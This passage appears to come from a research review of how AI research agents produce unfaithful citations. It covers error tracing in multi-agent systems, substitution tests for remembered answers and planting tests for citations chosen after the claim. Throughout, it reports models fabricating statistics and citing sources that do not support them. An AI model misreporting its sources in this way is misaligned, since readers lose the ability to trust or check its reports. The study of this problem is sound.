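To find the origin of a faulty sentence in the final report, the software first tests the sentence at the orchestrator. If the sentence fails, the software attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise, it goes to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and tests those. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

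Graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand, and the software chose the same label for 76% of them. The students' instructions describe only sentences from final reports, so people may not have checked the error rates for the searcher and researcher agents.

### Condensing one document or several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled 110–200 outputs from each agent:

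| System | Agent | Model | Main input | Outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | Tavily | One page | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, answers | Tavily | Three pages | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Extracts and answers | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Researchers' notes | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | GPT-5 nano | One page | 6.4% |
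| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | Summaries and extracts | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | Researchers' notes | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | Reporter's draft | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Search results and pages | 50.0% |
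| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Researchers' answers and page summaries | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed a single document made errors in 0.9–14.9% of their outputs. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 62.0% of its answers, although it had only three pages to combine. AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sentences.

The models differ in strength from role to role, so this is not a controlled test. But differences in model strength can't account for the whole contrast. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in MS-Agent, had the lowest error rate in that system. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for the researcher and 92.5% for the orchestrator.

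Part of the difference comes from the task, because an agent summarizing one page has only one possible source and can't cite the wrong one. Without citation errors, the gap is smaller but remains. Hallucinations made up 92% of the errors by MS-Agent's researcher and 79% of those by AI-Q's, or 43% and 56% of all their sampled sentences.

Two features of the study probably widen the gap. MS-Agent passes on pages of under 2,000 characters without summarising them, so some of the 110 items behind its 0.9% error rate (one error) may be plain copies. The judge is also more likely to miss a supporting passage when an agent has more input, and would then count the supported claim as a hallucination.

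The orchestrators are the best evidence that merging documents doesn't have to produce fabricated claims. AI-Q's orchestrator combined notes from several researchers, but hallucinations made up only 31% of its errors and appeared in about 10% of its sentences. MS-Agent's orchestrator had no hallucinations in the sample. But each orchestrator ran on one of its system's strongest models and worked from text that other agents had already condensed. To isolate the effect of merging, researchers could give one model the same three pages, first one at a time and then together.

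Another possible cause is that similar passages compete with each other, as the experiment by Levy and colleagues suggested. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They replaced 15 of the 19 closest competitors with less related passages of the same length. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 30.5% for Phi-2 and from 22.0% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5, though the Qwen2.5 gain could be due to chance. With only the right passage, both models scored above 50%. Competition therefore accounted for a small part of the drop from that score, although four close competitors remained in the easier version.

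### Two studies in one sentence

Merging documents can create a false finding. Suppose an agent reads two studies of smart water meters, set in the fictional towns of Westhaven and Eastmere. The Westhaven study followed apartment residents, whose water use fell 3 percent. The Eastmere study covered all households, whose use fell 12 percent. The agent writes, "Smart meters cut water use among apartment residents by 12 percent." Neither study supports this sentence, which combines the population from Westhaven with the figure from Eastmere.

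To avoid this, a model has to check whether claims that look compatible refer to the same period, population or definition, as Wu, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. It can't check this if an earlier agent shortened the Westhaven study to "meters reduce use in apartments" and the Eastmere study to "down 12%".

Readers and automated judges can easily miss a merged finding. If the agent links both studies, a reader will find apartment residents in one and the 12 percent figure in the other. Hirsch and colleagues' judge is allowed to combine evidence from several documents, because many legitimate sentences require it. Its instructions also define a sentence as fully supported when the documents support "most" of its information, so it might pass the apartment sentence. If the judge caught the error, it would label the sentence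 a hallucination, the same label it gives to something a model made up from memory. The error rates therefore don't show how many hallucinations came from merging.

Checking smaller claims doesn't always help either. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes paragraphs that models wrote from the Wikipedia pages of different people with the same name. Some paragraphs combined these people's lives into what read as one biography. Each fact was true of one of them, so an audit that checked each fact separately could pass the whole paragraph.

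Two of AI-Q's errors came from combining real documents. Its researcher wrote that the consulting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article. In another report, the orchestrator described how long central banks' reserve portfolios last on average, but cited one survey for figures that the researcher had taken from a different World Bank document. Both sentences may be true, since the agents had sources for every part. But a reader who opens the link won't find the figures, or learn whether the two documents cover the same year and institutions.

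Models can also make the opposite mistake and count one study as several. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models answering medical questions give the evidence too much credit when several publications come from the same clinical trial. An agent that found three articles about the Eastmere figures might report that three studies agree.

### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

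Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator (200 errors), 14.8% to the researcher (35) and 0.4% to the searcher. But the orchestrator made errors in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, less than half the researcher's rate.

One reason the orchestrator accounts for most of the errors is that every sentence in the final report passes through it, while much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, so about 41 of every 100 sentences that needed support lacked it. If the orchestrator caused 31 of those 41 failures, the other agents would have caused only about ten. The orchestrator's share would then be about three quarters, close to the measured share.

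The tracing rule also attributes some shared errors to the orchestrator alone. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the software finds the missing citation first and stops. So the orchestrator did something wrong in 84.7% of the errors, but a perfect orchestrator would eliminate a smaller share, because some of those sentences would still contain the researcher's invention.

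The rule matters even more for TrajectoryKit, where the orchestrator received all the blame. Its error rate was 92.5%, so hardly any of its sentences passed the first test, and the software rarely examined the agents below it. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator received 52.6% of the blame and the reporter 47.4%. The researcher received none, even though nearly half of its sentences contained errors.

Errors made by lower-level agents do sometimes reach the reader, much as an early mistake can spread within a single agent's run. In one case, AI-Q's searcher wrote that a new office of the US Space Force would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim found in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles about the office. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the links.

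Rewriting can also make a fabrication harder to spot. A researcher agent in AI-Q made up a procedure, with commands, for resizing a computer cluster on a schedule in Google's cloud, and cited Google's documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a general remark that such schedules are possible. The remark sounds plausible and links to a real page on the right subject, but it leaves out the commands, which a reader could have tested.

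### Lost citations and fabricated content

Most of AI-Q's final errors were citation problems, and about 31% were hallucinations. Nearly half of the orchestrator's errors (48%) were sentences with no citation. For example, a researcher agent correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings, but the orchestrator paraphrased the note and left out the link. Restoring the link would fix an error like this, and simple changes to AI-Q raised its citation recall.

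In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up only about 11% of the final errors. Its agents refer to their notes by internal codes, which the orchestrator is supposed to replace with web addresses. The orchestrator sometimes left the codes in the report, where they mean nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues treated each leftover code as a missing citation, even if the note behind it had a good source.

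The 31% for AI-Q may understate how much of the content was fabricated. When the software finds a missing citation at the orchestrator, it doesn't check whether the note behind the sentence was true to its sources. Given how often AI-Q's researcher hallucinated, some of the sentences with lost citations probably came from invented notes.

In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of the final errors, and citation recall was only 7.1%. When Hirsch and colleagues read the reports, they repeatedly found precise statistics cited to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality, so a polished report can have very few supported claims.

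Hirsch and colleagues attribute this difference to the small model that runs all of TrajectoryKit's agents. This explanation fits the low hallucination rates of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 orchestrators, but they acknowledge that they only observed the pattern. The systems also differ in design. For instance, AI-Q's orchestrator, unlike TrajectoryKit's, can call up a list of every source its agents have verified. Running TrajectoryKit with a stronger model would separate the two explanations.

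### The wrong author for a real paper

Commercial agents seldom reveal enough of a run to trace an error this way. In *ReportBench*, a test based on published literature surveys, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a sentence by OpenAI's Deep Research that appears to combine two papers. It credits "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" and others with a way of training models to write database queries in SQL, using a reward of 1 if the query produces the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The link leads to *Reasoning-SQL* by Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), which covers this kind of training but has no author called Kulkarni.

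A researcher named Kulkarni did publish on the subject, though the report doesn't cite that work. Li and colleagues guess that the model had seen it in training and credited Kulkarni with the wrong paper. If they mean *Reinforcing Code Generation* by Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), this is unlikely, because that paper appeared in June 2025, after the April 16 release of o3, the model behind Deep Research at the time (OpenAI, 2025). Li and colleagues collected the reports in July, so the agent could have found Kulkarni's name while searching and attached it to the other paper. The model may also have learned the name in training from Kulkarni's earlier work. We would need a log of the run to tell which happened.

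Correcting the link would not have made the sentence true, because it doesn't describe Kulkarni and Srikumar's method either. They subtract 100 points for a query that fails to run, give up to 100 for a partly correct answer and add 1,000 for a fully correct one. They mention an all-or-nothing reward but reject it for giving the model too little feedback.

### Earlier studies that only seem to match

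A model can also treat two studies as one by ignoring the differences between them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. Zyskind removed the paper that answered each question, then had six leading systems search the earlier literature and report whether anyone had studied the question.

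One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. That paper tested other settings and used far more of each person's history. When GPT-6 Sol read the full text separately, it agreed that several key parts of the study differed from the question.

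Zyskind counted a "near-match claim" whenever an answer implied that a cited paper differed from the question in at most one core part (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design). Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong. The systems rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the cited papers separately.

Zyskind also altered questions that published papers had already answered, by changing two core parts or moving the question to a distant field. Three of the systems made 138 wrong near-match claims about these questions, and 109 of them concerned the paper Zyskind had built the question from. The systems seem to have missed the differences because the remaining parts were similar. In the separate checks, the systems rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one changed part.

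These systems were describing one paper at a time, not merging several into a finding. Zyskind cites a closer case, an experiment in which a model dismissed a new combination of ideas because it had found the parts in separate papers. The errors resemble the apartment example, since a statement that is true in one setting is applied to another where it is false.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the systems tested, also graded how closely each paper matched. But excluding Astra's answers, the systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. They evidently could recognise most of these differences, yet they left them out of their ordinary answers. The separate check gave them one paper, usually its full text, and a direct question about how well it matched, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

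## Remembered answers in place of retrieved text: the substitution test

The tests on footballers' former clubs couldn't isolate the effect of memory, because the prompts named the old club. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) isolated it by replacing the answer the model remembered with a false one in the retrieved text.

### Changing a date and asking again

In the substitution test, a model first answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. One question was who played Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The film's year, 1977, appeared in both the passages and the answer. The researchers' software replaced 1977 with 1952 throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages that no longer contained that year, so it had evidently remembered the date from training.

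When asked about the first iPhone, the model did take the year from the passages. After the software replaced 2007 with 1967 in them, the model answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

The software skips dates that appear in the question, since the model could copy them from there. It also discards the 19–24% of answers that contain neither the true nor the false date. The result applies only to the date, because the model may still have read the actor's name in the passages.

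The unedited passages contained every date tested, so every claim in the test was supported. The test measures how many of these claims the model would have written even if its sources had disagreed. Such a claim becomes an error only when the page and the model's memory differ, for instance because the fact has changed since training.

### How often the models kept the remembered date

Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 800 factual questions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training.

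| Model | Remembered claims | 95% interval | Remembered claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

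In the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, though it was almost the same for the 3B and 7B models. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

Larger models memorize more facts, which probably explains part of the rise. Qwen2.5-7B could give the date without passages for 220 of the claims. After the edit, it kept the original date in 13.2% of those claims, compared with only 2.9% of the claims where it couldn't give the date from memory. But even when it could, it usually followed the false date in the passages (191 of 220 claims).

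The number of passages made no clear difference. Qwen2.5-7B kept the remembered date in 9.1% of cases with one passage and 7.7% with ten. This is some evidence that a crowded context doesn't make a model rely more on its memory, although research agents read far more than ten passages. The number of sample answers in the prompt mattered more. The rate rose from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four.

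### The size of the change, and a fault in the editing

The rates in the table come from moving dates by 18–40 years. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes with two of the models:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models kept the true date more often when the false one was less plausible, so the test partly measures their ability to spot an absurd date. The rates for the smallest change to the date are the best estimate of how often a model would ignore a believable page, and they are roughly half to two thirds of those in the main results.

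An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because the software edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might date the games to 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as remembered. The researchers found the error when people checked a sample of the labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On a set of questions that ask for lists, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Any similar test will exaggerate the role of memory if the true answer remains in the prompt.

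### Why checking for support doesn't reveal memory

In the four models larger than 1.5B parameters, 89–100% of remembered claims still carried a citation, about the same as for other claims. Readers therefore can't recognise a remembered claim by a missing citation.

Checking the claim against its source can't show whether the answer was remembered either. In the unedited case, the passage cited for 1977 gives that year, so even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

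After the edit, Abbas and colleagues tested four small entailment models as checkers. These models judge whether one text implies another. On average, they gave a remembered claim a lower support score than a claim taken from the passages 53% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. They should have done much better, because the cited passage now contradicted the remembered claim. Showing the main checker only the cited passage for Qwen2.5-7B's claims didn't improve its result.

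This failure is odd because a simple text search would have worked. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 remembered dates appeared in the passage the model cited, while 96.5% of the other dates did. Yet the checker gave the remembered claims a higher average support score than the others (0.33 against 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Abbas and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains the unedited case but not the edited one, where the passage disagrees with the answer. A simpler explanation is that the checkers respond to the topic that the claim and passage share, and miss the wrong year. They also gave low scores to claims whose dates were in the cited passage, so they seem to have been unreliable on this material in general. DeepHalluBench's first check used a similar kind of model, but its strict threshold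 should have limited the errors.

A large language model acting as a judge might notice the wrong year, but what it learned in training can also affect its judgment. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it conflicted with what the model had learned, even though it matched the reference answer. A judge that had learned the year as 1977 could make the opposite mistake and accept 1977 when the cited passage gives 1952.

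A better test compares the model's certainty about the date with and without the passages. When Abbas and colleagues did this, the change in certainty ranked a remembered claim above one that was not remembered about 79% of the time. But remembered claims are rare, so at best 45% of the claims the test flagged were remembered. The test also flags claims the model could have recalled, though the model often did not rely on memory for them.

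### Reporting the false date and objecting to it

When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B reported that year with citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers hadn't planned for this kind of response, but the model gave both dates and objected to the source in 140 cases, a quarter of its total. Qwen2.5-7B did this once and Llama five times. Qwen2.5-14B still objected in 43 cases where the change was 2–5 years, so it wasn't only catching impossible dates.

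Abbas and colleagues count these answers as taken from the passages because the answers report the false date. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of remembered claims from 13.3% to 20.0%. The three people who checked the labels often classified such answers as remembered. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either date alone, because it gives the source's date and a reason to doubt it.

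### When trusting memory is good judgement

A model that answers "2007" after reading that the iPhone came out in 1967 fails the substitution test but gives the right answer. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting an impossible date is good behaviour. Following pages too readily has caused real errors. In May 2024, a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum (Pham Van and Tran, 2026, *Don't Pick a Winner*). In *DRNOISE*, a single false article changed most of the agents' answers.

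Pham Van and Tran treat the choice as a problem in probability. When a page and the model's memory disagree, at most one of them is right. Given evidence $E$ about the two sources, such as the kind of page, the odds in favour of the page are

$$\frac{P(\text{page right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{page right})}{P(\text{memory right})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{page right})}{P(E\mid\text{memory right})}$$

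The first ratio on the right depends on the subject. Suppose that in disagreements about footballers' current clubs, the page is right 90% of the time and memory 5%, which gives odds of 18 to 1 for the page. If the page is an anonymous post, and such posts are six times as common when memory is right as when the page is right, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the model should still follow the page. For the year of a famous old film, the starting odds might be 3 to 1 for memory, and the same anonymous post would raise them to 18 to 1 for memory.

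So no fixed rule works everywhere. Pham Van and Tran asked the same questions with correct and incorrect supplied facts, and scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5, methods that relied on the supplied facts scored 64–72 when the facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that put memory first avoided scores that low, but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts.

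In a report with citations, the link should also lead to a page that contains whichever date the model chooses. The model made a good choice in using 1977 for *Smokey and the Bandit*, but it should not have cited three passages that no longer contained that year. It should have objected to the passages or left the date without a citation.

### How the task changes which source wins

Instructions can have a much larger effect than anything Abbas and colleagues varied. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted it:

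| Model | Document alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

Without the document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so they didn't always know the answer it contradicted. But Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted a lone false document nearly as often for the best-known subjects as for lesser-known ones. Fame did make a difference when the models had first given their own answer. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of famous ones.

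A research agent may be in a similar position when it has already written a plan or an interim summary. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* placed a model's own confidently stated wrong answer in the conversation, then supplied passages containing the right one. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b repeated the wrong answer in 0.6–3.0% of responses. Nemotron did so in 27.5%, and in 49.1% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right. Nemotron is close in size to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so size can't explain the difference.

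Sun and colleagues found that instructions work less well on harder material, in their case longer passages and questions with more than one defensible answer. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate if the passage contained something implausible than if it matched the model's beliefs. When told to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted that knowledge. The model therefore drew on both sources even when told to use only one.

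### From short questions to long reports

The models that Abbas and colleagues tested are far smaller than those behind commercial research agents, and the rise within the Qwen family doesn't predict what larger models do. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, but the later stages of training lowered the rate by an average of 12.7 points for Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 for one version of Ministral. Rewording the question changed Qwen3-14B's rate by up to 95 points. Effects this large could easily outweigh a trend across five sizes of one model.

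Research agents also choose what to read, so memory can influence them before they retrieve any pages. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tested large search agents on hard questions with short answers, more than half of the agents' search queries started from the model's own guesses instead of something it had found. An agent that searches for its remembered answer is more likely to find pages that agree with that answer, and can then cite them correctly.

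However, irrelevant search results sometimes led these agents away from answers they could have given from memory. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the agents solved only 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without any search tool. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

The closest test of frontier agents involves data analysis. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in biological datasets so that it supported a different answer. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells and genes, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. The 30% is much higher than the rates for dates, but analysing a dataset is harder than reading a year in a passage, so some agents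 may have kept the original answer because their analysis failed.

Even if a model answers from memory fairly often, few claims in its report would directly contradict their sources. Suppose that a page and the model's memory disagree on one claim in 20, and that the model keeps its own version in 8.5% of those cases, as Qwen2.5-14B did with small changes. About 0.4% of claims would contradict their source. In DeepHalluBench, 22–32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. Memory could explain much of that only if agents also use it when their pages contain nothing on the point, a case the substitution test doesn't cover.

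Whether a model substitutes remembered answers for retrieved text depends on the model and its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports on a model that had to answer only from the supplied text. Given true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, often answered from memory when its search tool reported no reliable results. In their study of everyday chats, Amani and colleagues found claims that matched no cited or retrieved page, and these scored lowest for factual accuracy. They suggest that these claims may have come from memory, but their data can't confirm it.

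No published study appears to have run the substitution test on long reports with citations. Abbas and colleagues came closest, with questions that call for longer explanations. Qwen2.5-7B kept the remembered value in 4 of 89 cases. To test a research agent, researchers could save everything it retrieved, change some dates by a few years wherever they appear in the pages, titles, snippets and notes, and have it write the report again from the edited material. They would need several reports from the unedited material for comparison, because an agent seldom writes the same report twice. Deleting a fact from the saved material, instead of changing it, would test whether the agent fills the gap from memory.

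## Citations chosen after the claim: the planting test

In the substitution test, researchers change a fact in the retrieved passages and see whether the model's answer changes too. In the planting test, they instead add a few words to a passage unrelated to the claim and see whether the model starts citing it. A model that cites the passage it took the claim from should keep its original citation.

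Wallat and colleagues introduced the planting test in 2024, along with the distinction between correct and faithful citations. They reasoned that if the answer stays the same, irrelevant additions shouldn't change a faithful citation.

### The first planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere designed to answer questions from documents. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. Following Cohere's instructions, the model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite. It then wrote the answer twice, first without citations and then with them.

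Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, typically a short phrase such as "Emperor Penguin". The researchers copied these words to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 55% when the answer already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had classified it as relevant but hadn't cited it.

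The researchers conclude in the abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. The percentages appear to leave out the 30–37% of reruns in which the model no longer produced the original words. If those reruns count as cases where the model didn't cite the altered passage, the 57% falls to 36–40%. Command R+ can also cite several passages for the same words, so it may have added the altered passage and kept the original citation. The researchers did no comparison runs without the planted words. They call their analysis limited and ask for stricter controls.

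### Four words in a plot summary

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the substitution test. They required the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation.

When asked "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?", Qwen answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from Ledger's Wikipedia article. Another of the five passages summarised the plot of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon. The researchers added four words from Qwen's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the plot summary. Qwen gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in its context.

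The software always plants the four consecutive words with the most characters in the sentence. After the rerun, it finds the sentence most similar to the original and checks whether that sentence cites the altered passage. It doesn't check whether the original citation was correct.

### What the planted words changed

To measure the effect of the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan compare each run with a control run that uses the same passages without them:

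$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, the researchers plant the words in a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. Removing the words restores the original prompt. Because the model always picks the most likely next fragment, it then repeats the original answer with the same citations. The control rate is therefore zero, so the attributable rate is the share of citations that moved.

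A second version of the test first replaces an uncited passage with one from a different question. Models might cite the new passage even without planted words, so this version needed real control runs. The models cited the new passage in only 17 of the 7,625 control runs.

In a third version, they plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The table shows the results for Qwen. Three of the question sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

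| Question set | Uncited passage: attributable rate | Passage from another question: attributable rate | Already cited passage: cited after planting | Already cited passage: cited in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% | 100% |

The third version's figures of 79–90% count a citation to the altered passage anywhere in the answer, and the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. The rate therefore started at 100%, so planting words couldn't raise it, but any change to the prompt could lead the model to drop a citation. As a result, the attributable rate in the last column is negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. The 79–90% figures therefore don't show what share of citations are post-rationalised.

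When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that had supplied the planted words, the third version gave attributable rates of 11–20%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions to make this estimate reliable. Wallat and colleagues' 55% also comes from passages the answer already cited, but they describe checking the citation on the planted words specifically, which should have avoided the worst of this error.

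Khan and Bhuyan's overall figure of one in seven fits NQ and HAGRID, but across all three Wikipedia sets the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from a single document, so the model had little choice of source. These questions can't explain the whole effect, because HAGRID has none of them and its rate was just as high.

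### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a higher reward. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether rewarding correct answers also improves citations, using three agents built from the same Qwen model.

*Search-R1* (2025) rewards the agent only for a final answer that matches the reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) rewards correct formatting and word overlap with the reference answer. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for evidence. The agent copies out the relevant text it has found, a second model answers the question from that text, and the agent gets a higher reward if that answer is right. None of these rewards depends on which passage a sentence cites.

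The table shows how often each agent's citation moved to an uncited passage after planting:

| Question set | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The difference was not significant on any set when the researchers planted the words in passages from other questions. Of the three agents, only R-Search was rewarded for evidence in training, but it could earn that reward without recording which passage the evidence came from.

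The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. On NQ, that is half of the original model's rate, so training could have cut moved citations by a third without the study detecting it. The results rule out a large improvement on the Wikipedia questions, but not a modest one.

The test also gave the agents five fixed passages and no way to search, although their developers had trained them to search repeatedly. Search-R1 declined to answer 24–52% of the questions, depending on the question set, compared with 17–37% for the original model. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, where it could search, Search-R1 almost never declined. If the questions it skipped here were the hardest to cite correctly, its results look better than they should.

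The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because there was no version of Qwen trained on the same material without reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried this. An agent might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where the test always puts them, without learning to cite the passages it used.

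### How one model decides to cite

The planting test doesn't show how a model chooses a citation. To find out, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a single document, and told it to cite the document only if it had used it.

The model answered each question twice. In one run, the document stated the answer, for example that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other, it stated an unrelated fact in the same sentence form, so the model had to answer from memory. The researchers selected cases in which the model's next step after the answer clearly differed between the two runs. It was more likely to open a bracket for a citation than to end the sentence when the document was relevant, and the reverse when it was unrelated.

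They then used activation patching, which means copying the numbers that one part of the model computes in one run into the same place in the other run. If $d$ is the model's score for the opening bracket minus its score for the full stop, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 6 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's numbers into the unrelated run raises $d$ to −1, that component restores 30% (3/10) of the preference for citing.

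An early component processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and the result then passes to the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but changing the numbers at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. It seems that the model marks a name in the question when the document also contains it, and that this mark affects whether it cites the document.

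Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but most of those that helped restore the preference brought back only 10–30% of it on their own. This suggests several conditions must hold before the model cites.

If the model cited the document because it had read "Kampala" there, the numbers at the answer word should strongly influence the citation. Van Dort and Heuss report that those numbers were not among the most decisive influences. The researchers could also change citations while barely affecting answers. Strengthening the most important components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. So citing seems to be at least partly separate from finding the answer.

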